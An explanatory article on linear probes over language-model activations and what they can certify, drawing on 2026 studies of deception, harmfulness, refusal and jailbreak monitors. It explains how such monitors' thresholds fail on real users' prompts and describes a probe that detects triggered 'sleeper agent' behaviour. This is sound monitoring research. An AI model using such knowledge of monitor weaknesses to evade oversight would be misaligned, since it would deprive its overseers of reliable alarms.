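# When Linear Probes Can Certify What a Model Has Decided or Represents

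## What a linear probe is and what it would mean for one to certify something

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input or behaviour from the network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict whether a statement the model has just read is false, or whether the model will refuse a request. Researchers build probes to study what language models represent. They also use them as monitors, because a probe reuses computation the model already does and adds very little of its own.

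A probe returns a number for any input, but whether that number supports a claim about the model well enough for someone else to rely on the claim depends on what the claim is.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. That list is the activation, written h. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. The model starts from a stored embedding of each token and works through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this case. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats every token separately, transforms the result. Neither module overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what was already there:

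h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is usually called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a single matrix converts the activation into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick its next token.

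An activation at layer 14 is therefore an intermediate result of the model's computation. Some of the information in it will affect the output, but later layers may not use all of it.

### Building a probe

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers because they measure the model without influencing it.

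Training a linear probe starts with labelled inputs. To train a probe for deception, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, placed each of 306 true facts in an assistant's reply twice, once under a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once under a prompt describing a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and gave the probe only the activations over the remaining words. Those words are identical in the two versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt.

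The next step is to run the model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and leave the model's weights alone. Then one fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for positive examples and low for negative ones. (The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results.) The vector w is the probe direction. Last comes a threshold t: the probe answers yes when s exceeds t. The activations where s equals t form a flat surface at right angles to w, and that surface is the probe's decision boundary.

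There are two usual ways to get w. The difference of class means needs no training at all: average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract,

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

A common threshold puts the boundary halfway between the two means. Logistic regression instead converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b together to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

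The two methods can give different directions because the difference of means ignores how widely each class spreads. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along each of two coordinates, but examples within a class have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally, even though the first separates the classes better because it is less noisy. The Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, so here it weights the first coordinate nine times as heavily. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better than the Fisher discriminant, and logistic regression approaches the same direction given enough data.

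The choice between the two fits matters more in some cases than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For compassion they nearly coincided (0.99 on a Llama model, 0.98 on a Qwen model). For honesty on Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80. The fit that better separates the classes is also not always the one that better describes the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argued for the difference of means because logistic regression can miss the direction of truth when an unrelated feature also varies in the data. Since a concept doesn't have a single probe, any claim about a probe has to specify how it was fitted.

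### Ranking cases and deciding them

Two rates describe a probe with a threshold. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that score above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that do. Papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half:

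AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

If a probe gives four positive cases scores of 2.9, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.1, and four negative cases scores of 1.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.6, its AUROC is 1 because every positive outscores every negative. Which cases raise an alarm also depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
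|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 1 |

People set thresholds on one batch of data and use them on another, so they can end up with a bad threshold even though nobody who could see these eight scores would choose 1.0. If every score in the next batch is one point higher, the threshold of 2.0, which was sensible for the first batch, gives a false-alarm rate of 75%, while AUROC stays the same.

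Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a linear probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. They set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on curated instructions, but on prompts from real users the rate was between 12% and 20%, depending on the model. Even when the false alarm rate stays within its target, a monitor may catch fewer positive cases than its AUROC suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports an AUROC of 0.957 for a monitor for high-stakes requests that uses both activations and the visible text. At a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the positive cases.

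Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because no threshold carries over between fitting methods or between datasets. That is a fair reason to compare probes by AUROC, but the lack of a transferable threshold is a problem for anyone who has to run an alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold.

### Decisions and concepts

A model's decision is what it will output, such as whether it will refuse or comply, or answer "true" or "false". When there are two candidate answers, the logit margin measures the decision. The margin is the model's output score for one answer minus its score for the other, so the preferred answer changes when the margin crosses zero. A concept is something the model represents about its input, for instance that a request is harmful. Decisions can be labeled by running the model and recording what it does, but labeling a concept such as harmfulness requires a standard outside the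 model for which requests are harmful.

Because models usually refuse harmful requests, it is easy to confuse representing a request as harmful with deciding to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) describes a setting where the first often happens without the second. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests averaged 87.9% in ten languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. Yet a harmfulness direction computed only from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the languages tested. In many of these cases, harmfulness could be read from the model's activations even though the model complied.

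A model's directions for harmfulness and refusal can also differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which puts them about 81 degrees apart. A probe that correctly classifies every request as harmful or harmless can therefore still be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

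### Certificates, and four claims to certify

A certificate is a claim about a named model and a named range of inputs, together with the evidence for the claim and a bound on how often it is wrong. For example, a developer might certify that a particular probe, at a particular threshold, raises an alarm on at most 5% of harmless requests like those this version of the model received in October. The certificate would also include evidence that the procedure used to set the threshold misses that target at most one time in twenty. It would no longer apply if the developer retrained the model or if users started writing in a language absent from the October requests.

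Some researchers use "certify" more strictly, to mean a proof that covers every input in a neighbourhood. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved such guarantees for attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. They tested two heads of GPT-2 small that earlier work had grouped together, allowing every coordinate of the input embeddings to shift by up to 0.0005. They could certify that one head kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. This kind of guarantee is stronger than any a sample can give, but it covers a tiny neighbourhood. Even a shift two to four times as large covers only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. The proof therefore doesn't extend to a reworded version of the same prompt, so a certificate about the requests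 real users send has to rest on statistics.

There are four claims that someone might want a probe to support. For a harmfulness probe they are:

- Decodability: a probe can predict from the activations whether a request is harmful.
- Concept validity: the probe responds to harm itself, and not to something that tends to accompany harm, such as hostile wording.
- Use: the model's behaviour depends causally on what the probe reads.
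- Bounded error: an alarm built on the probe goes wrong at no more than a stated rate, on stated inputs.

None of these follows from the one before it.

Decodability does not establish concept validity, as Klein (2026) shows with simple arithmetic in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for some accompanying attribute. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 1, because the second is at least 1 whenever the concept is present and at most 0.5 whenever it is absent. But changing N alone moves the second score by half the distance between the classes. Klein then trained probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses' on data where gender and occupation were strongly correlated. On one model, 65 probes had statistically equivalent AUROC, but swapping only the gender of the person described moved their scores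 by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeon and nurse.

A probe with concept validity may still detect information the model doesn't use, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe direction changed the model's behaviour in some cases. When the choice of features took into account how active they were, ablation changed behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model relies on, and finding that out requires intervening on the activations.

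Showing that a model uses a direction also doesn't bound the error of a probe that reads it. When Aziz and colleagues removed their harmfulness direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model almost stopped refusing harmful requests in well-resourced languages, so the direction does affect its behavior. But harmful requests in poorly resourced languages score lower along that direction, so a threshold set on English and other well-resourced languages can be very inaccurate for them. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often helped.

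A probe can work as an alarm even if nobody has shown that the model uses the direction it reads, so bounded error does not require all three of the other claims. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction came from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Whether the model uses that direction hardly matters for detection, as long as the direction remains associated with the behaviour. Gao likewise treats causal benefit as a separate audit, not as a step between a readable representation and a valid alarm. An alarm does need a threshold with a guarantee, and deployment data that resemble the data used to set that threshold.

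### Why linear

A more flexible classifier, say one with hidden layers of its own, will often predict better than a linear probe. Why not use it?

A more powerful classifier's success is weaker evidence about the model. Processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could recover almost any property from the very first layer by doing the necessary computation itself. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same file in raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains the lion, but a person could not quickly find it there. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, their linear probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input and 31% at the last block. The error fell because the network had rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use, and a linear probe measures that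 rearrangement.

A flexible probe can mislead. Suppose a layer stores whether a request mentions a weapon along one direction, whether it mentions a school along another, and nothing else. No linear probe can read off "exactly one of the two", because no flat boundary separates those cases from "both" and "neither". A probe with a hidden layer can, because it computes the answer from the two stored features. Its accuracy would reflect the probe's own computation rather than something the layer already represented. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for signs of a model's errors in its activations, uses a linear probe for this sort of reason.

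Restricting a probe to linear boundaries does not fully prevent it from fitting arbitrary labels. Bajwa and Poesio's 306 pairs make 612 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where some linear boundary will separate 612 points under almost any labelling, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore worthless as evidence, and even held-out accuracy needs controls.

A linear probe can also miss information that a model has and uses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy. In runs where it learned an unusual internal code, a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

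Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary language models are different, because their components pass information through linear maps, and any feature read through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context. This helps explain why linear probes succeed as often as they do, but the theorem covers only features that a linear map can already decode, so it assumes most of what one would want it to prove. That assumption is safe at the output, because the model computes its logits with a linear map. For a concept in the middle layers, one has to test whether a linear map can decode it.

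## When a linear readout is the model's own decision boundary

In one case a linear probe gives a model's decision exactly, and nobody has to train it. Suppose a model must answer YES or NO and picks whichever of those two tokens has the higher logit. The output matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the product of its vector with h, which here means the activation after the last layer and the final normalisation. Let u be the YES vector minus the NO vector. The logit margin is then

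m = u·h

and the model answers YES when m is positive and NO when it is negative. As Villuri, Shaik and Doboli note in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the answer depends on nothing except the sign of this one number. A probe with w = u and a threshold of zero does the same calculation as the model, so it matches the model's choice on every input, including inputs that nobody has tested. (If the output layer adds a constant to each logit, the difference between the two constants becomes the probe's offset b.)

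The model's output layer is in effect a logistic probe. If one ignores all other tokens, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is the formula that logistic regression fits.

The threshold matters as much as the direction. Suppose activations have two entries and u = (1, −1). A valid argument produces the state (3, 1) and an invalid one produces (2.2, 1). Their margins are 3 − 1 = 2 and 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, both positive, so the model answers YES to both. A probe with direction u and threshold 1.6 classifies the validity of both arguments correctly, but wrongly predicts that the model will answer NO to the invalid one. Lowering the threshold to zero makes the probe predict both answers correctly, but it can then no longer tell which argument is valid.

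Even the exact probe certifies only a choice between two tokens. Interpreting that choice as *refusal* or *validity* depends on the question, because the vector u is the same whether the model is answering YES to a question about logic or to one about the weather. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts, and that many concepts take a phrase or a paragraph to express.

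### What breaks the identity

The identity assumes that the model must choose one of two tokens immediately. If it can write freely, its first token might be neither. Asking it to reason first also changes the outcome being predicted. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) distinguishes producing a certain answer token next from writing a rationale and then arriving at that answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews evidence that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the one the model gives in text, especially in models that follow instructions poorly.

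An answer may also have several spellings. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and so on, does the same for "False", and compares the logarithms of the two sums. Each probability depends exponentially on h, so the boundary between the sums is generally curved and no single linear probe reproduces it. Adding up the spellings can also change the answer. If the probabilities are 0.35 for "B", 0.30 for "A", 0.20 for "a" and 0.05 for "b", the most likely token is "B", but "A" and "a" total 0.50, against 0.40 for "B" and "b". *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many reversals of this kind.

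If the model samples its answer at temperature T, which controls how random the output is, it answers YES with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the margin. At temperature 1, a margin of 1.2 gives YES about 77% of the time, so the sign of the margin only shows which answer is more likely. Sampling may matter little when margins are large. *MORABLES* (2025) compared sampled first tokens with the highest-probability answers on 100 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy for Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o.

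At earlier layers the calculation is unfinished. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, and leaving the final normalisation aside, the margin splits into two parts:

u·h (final) = u·h (layer 14) + u·(everything that later layers add)

If the first part is 1.2 and later layers contribute −2, the model answers NO. A probe at layer 14 may still predict the answer very well on a particular set of inputs, but that has to be tested empirically.

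### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a test in which the threshold accounts for most of the problem. They wrote each of 30 logical proof structures in 20 subject areas, giving 600 arguments. The model saw the premises and a candidate conclusion and had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 trials used the true conclusion, and the other half used a copy with one change of meaning, usually a reversed negation. A few changes only rearranged the words, such as by swapping "application" and "module" between two halves of a sentence.

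Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

The researchers then trained logistic probes to tell true conclusions from false ones. They held out one proof structure at a time and picked the layer using only the other 29. On the held-out structures, the probe's AUROC was 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the premises and the conclusion. Some of the probe's success came from false conclusions sounding odd, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model was given no premises. But where the false conclusion reused the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so in those cases at least, the model had partly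 worked out whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

Finding this out mostly doesn't require a probe, since the model's own margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. However, the margin was positive on every trial, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. As with the two states above, true conclusions tended to score higher than false ones, but both kinds were always on the YES side of the model's boundary.

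Changing the decision threshold corrects most of the errors. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 structures (about 2.93), tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold did equally well, but this relies on knowing that half the conclusions are true. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The mean margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the ranking of the trials stayed largely the same.

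The new threshold is specific to one prompt, however. When the researchers applied it to other phrasings of the question, accuracy was 77–83% where the offset was similar and 63–75% where it differed by about two standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, option order and meaningful answer labels, accuracy tended to be lower when the offset was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A certificate for a corrected threshold must therefore specify the prompt as well as the model.

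Larger models in the same family had much less to repair.

| Measurement on the logic test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

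The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to about 0.01. A probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials the 4B model got wrong. The 8B model's free-text accuracy fell for a different reason. Of its 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. The margin correctly identifies which of the two tokens that model prefers, but on those trials a user would not see that preference in the response.

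### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, as with Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose the failure.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
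| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

"Concealed" means that the property lies along a direction that u misses, without implying any intent to hide it. The logic test mainly shows miscalibration, but the probe does somewhat better than the margin, so a small remainder is concealed.

To check that this diagnosis could also come out negative, the researchers wrote a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must judge whether a statement of its final position is true. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path of the same length, so a classifier that saw only the statement scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the signal was nearly absent. For paths of two or three steps, they scored 0.587 and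 0.704. Here the probe adds more than it did on the logic test, but the signal it recovers is still weak.

A property is labeled "absent" when linear probes can't find it, so a property stored in a form they can't read would get the same label. The three categories also leave out reversed rankings. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters, with B standing for a supported conclusion, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, which is almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. Reversing the margin's sign would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

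These comparisons depend on the answer being a single token. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions freely, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness as well as the probes did. With labels based on keywords, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. With more careful labels from two AI judges, the text features did clearly better on the 4B model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under the strict standard. The text features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. A high probe AUROC in that setting therefore gives no reason to think that the activations hold anything the text doesn't. Text features are a useful baseline for probes in general.

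Claims that "models know more than they say" need more support than a comparison between a probe and the model's final answer, because the answer keeps only the sign of the margin between the output scores. A probe has to beat the margin itself to show that it has found information missing from those scores.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, describe what looks like a much larger gap. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning, in which the story contradicts common sense (for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer). In every model they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the story supports. The models' Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

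Miscalibration in the form of an offset could fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, which answered Yes to every question, just as Qwen3-0.6B did. It is a poor explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered Yes to 70% of the questions when Yes was correct for 47.5%. If its margin had ranked the questions perfectly and only the threshold had been off, it would have been right on every question where Yes was correct and on the 30% it answered No, for an accuracy of 77.5%. Its actual accuracy was 50%, so the ranking itself must have been faulty, at least around the threshold. This is some evidence for concealment over miscalibration.

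But the paper doesn't report the margin's AUROC, which is the number needed here. Ding and Zhang tried Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the model's scores, but the fit collapsed into a step function and is uninformative. They also passed activations from intermediate layers directly through the model's final normalisation and output matrix (the logit lens). The resulting answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of only 50% to 58%. But balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so an offset alone could produce such a score, and it doesn't show how well u ranks the questions at any layer.

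A more basic worry is that the probe could have done well by detecting how the question was phrased. Each causal question had a partner with cause and effect exchanged, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label was partly confounded with the question's format. They built stricter controls that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation, with 24 items in each of six families. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both correct on every control item, so there was no gap between them where the labels were most trustworthy.

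Changing the question changed the answers. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.5% on a Yes/No wording and 100% when it chose between two causal arrows labelled A and B. But the correct arrow was always A, and *From Retrieval to Weights* cites evidence that language models favour particular option labels regardless of content. *Causal Tongue-Tie* is good evidence that a Yes/No score can understate what a probe can predict, but weaker evidence that the models had worked out the causal answer and failed to express it.

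### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

The vector u is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates, and another model could produce identical outputs while using different ones. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out how different the two models' final activations can be. Their linear-head equivalence theorem makes three assumptions:

- Both models have final activations with d entries and compute their logits with a linear map, and the logits agree on every input in some set.
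- The first model's activations on those inputs span all d dimensions.
- Both output matrices have rank d, so every direction in activation space affects some logit.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that, for every input and every token's output vector v,

h′ = G h  and  v′ = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ v

where the primes mark the second model.

To prove this, we pick d tokens whose output vectors in the first model are linearly independent and stack those vectors as the rows of a square matrix L. We stack the same tokens' vectors from the second model into L′. Since the logits are equal, L′h′ = Lh. The second assumption guarantees that L′ is also invertible, so h′ = L′⁻¹Lh, where L′⁻¹L is the same matrix for every input. Matching the other logits then fixes the remaining output vectors.

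Lee and Kondor extend the result to three more cases. If the models agree only on probabilities, one can also add the same vector to every output vector, and it cancels out of u. This case requires the differences between output vectors to span the space. If the output layer has constants, the activations may also shift. If the logits agree only approximately, the activations are approximately related by a linear map, but the error bound gets worse when some direction barely affects the logits.

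Without the spanning assumptions, only the parts of the activations that affect the output probabilities have to correspond between models that behave identically. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved this in *All or None*, as part of a more general theorem that also covers models whose activations differ in length. The other parts can be anything, so a probe that reads one of them may have no counterpart in a model that behaves identically, and its success is not evidence about behaviour.

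For a probe w on the first model, the matching probe on the second is w′ = (Gᵀ)⁻¹w. Each input gets the same score from w′ as from w, because w′·h′ = w·h. Anything that depends only on the scores stays the same under the change of coordinates, including AUROC, the error rates at a threshold, and whether a linear boundary exists.

A change of coordinates can change the angle between two probe directions without changing a model's behaviour. If we double the second coordinate in the two-entry example, the states become (3, 2) and (2.2, 2), u becomes (1, −½), and the margins are still 2 and 1.2. A second probe with direction (1, 1), which is at right angles to the original u, becomes (1, ½). The cosine between the two directions is now 0.6 instead of 0, although neither model's behaviour has changed. Cosines between probe directions, such as the 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS,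 therefore depend on the coordinates used. One response is to choose a particular way of measuring angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a "causal inner product" under which three definitions of a linearly represented concept agree, but they agree only under a suitable choice of inner product.

Some ways of fitting a probe also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier Fisher discriminant example, dividing the noisier second coordinate by 3 makes the difference of means weight the original coordinates nine to one, as the Fisher discriminant does. This rescaling does not change the Fisher discriminant's scores.

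Claims that a probe relies on only a few entries of the activation can also fail when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to synthetic data and then changed the coordinates at random. A full quadratic probe, converted algebraically to the new coordinates, reproduced its scores almost perfectly, but a probe restricted to 50 terms in the original coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

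This does not invalidate a certificate for one fixed model with a stated w and threshold, because that model's coordinates do not change. The theorem matters when someone draws conclusions from the geometry or expects a direction to mean the same thing in another model. It holds only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, so equal outputs guarantee much less there.

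### When a decision becomes readable

Most useful monitors would have to work before the final layer of the final token, and for models that reason in text, a decision may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) examines when such a decision becomes readable. In the study, Qwen3-8B acts as an assistant that follows a group conversation and must choose at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. It can choose directly or write out its reasoning first.

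Just before the reasoning began, a linear probe for the eventual choice had an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at one quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and then rose to 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model fine-tuned to choose directly, the score was already 0.997 at the prompt.

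The 0.997 is about what we would expect from the margin identity, because the very next token is the decision and a linear map computes it. The 0.976 is harder to interpret, because the model has by then written its reasoning, which may well state the conclusion, and the probe could be detecting that statement. The results also come from short, reconstructed conversations. A probe trained on these was near chance on full conversations, although Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal in the full conversations before the reasoning started.

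Other researchers have found much earlier signals. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) fitted a difference-of-means probe at the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's later yes-or-no answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reviewing such work, mentions AUROCs above 0.9 on most tasks.

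A probe's accuracy in predicting tool calls doesn't by itself show that the model had already decided whether to make them. Suppose a model calls a calculator for 90% of arithmetic questions and 10% of all others. A probe that recognises arithmetic will predict the tool call with 90% accuracy, even if the model hasn't begun to choose. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped between 7% and 79% of choices by steering the activations, depending on the model and the benchmark.

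A useful test of whether a model has decided is to interrupt its reasoning, ask for the answer at once, and look at the margin. The margin identity gives exactly what the model would answer if it stopped there. This is more useful than asking whether the activations determine the answer, because if the model always picks its most likely token, the prompt determines everything that follows, and every decision would count as made before the first word. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) builds on this test and counts a model as committed once its directly elicited answer is correct and remains correct at every later checkpoint. In problems that involve carrying digits, probes read the carries better at the prompt than during the reasoning, but the elicited answer usually became stably correct only near the end.

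A probe for the final answer can also pick up a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this at moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. From the same activations, they trained one small bilinear classifier to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. Both classifiers compare the activation with a representation of each candidate. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for a baseline that uses only the fact that the next candidate is wrong. The second was right 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the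 model wrote the answer, accuracy had dropped to 38.9%, which fits a classifier that detects the word being written better than one that detects a settled decision.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern on general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-8B, using a classifier that could draw on all of the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Because they changed the model, the task and the classifier together, they cannot tell which of these reversed the result. Certifying that a model has decided by a certain point therefore requires running this comparison on that model and task.

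## Whether a probe reads the concept or something that goes with it

A probe learns to separate two sets of activations using only the label of the set each one belongs to. Its score can therefore depend on any feature that differs between the sets, even if that feature is not the concept.

Suppose a layer stores whether a request is harmful (T, either 0 or 1) along one direction. It stores whether the wording is hostile (N, also 0 or 1) along another direction at right angles to the first, twice as strongly. In the training data, 90% of harmful requests are hostile and 10% of harmless ones are. The class means then differ by 1 along the harm direction and by 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 along the hostility direction. A difference-of-means probe gives each request the score

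s = T + 3.2N

so hostile wording counts for more than three times as much as harm. On new requests with the same mix, the AUROC is 0.99. If half of each class is hostile, it drops to 0.75. If every harmful request is polite and every harmless one is hostile, it is 0. Logistic regression would cope better with this example, because harm alone separates the classes perfectly, but once the harm signal is noisy it too gains by using hostility. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem as long as that data has the same correlation.

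Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can detect a concept from its correlates alone. They trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected horseless images that the probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other horseless images, so its training data contained no horses. Across all 148 objects, probes trained this second way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the first probe's errors supplied the second probe's positive examples. Still,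 a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned a concept if a probe trained without examples of that concept does nearly as well.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with three kinds of measure: hard accuracy, segmentation scores and augmentation robustness. Their images come with masks that mark where each object is, so they can check whether a horse probe responds to the horse or to the field around it. Probes that take account of an object's position and tolerate shifts in it generally did better on the new measures. Most of the concepts people want to monitor in language models have no such masks, because a concept such as the harmfulness of a request isn't located in particular words. Researchers who probe text therefore have to rely on indirect controls.

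### Random labels

A probe with thousands of weights may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each word gets one of these tags at random and keeps it everywhere, so "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

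| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. This is another reason to prefer linear probes, although even a linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

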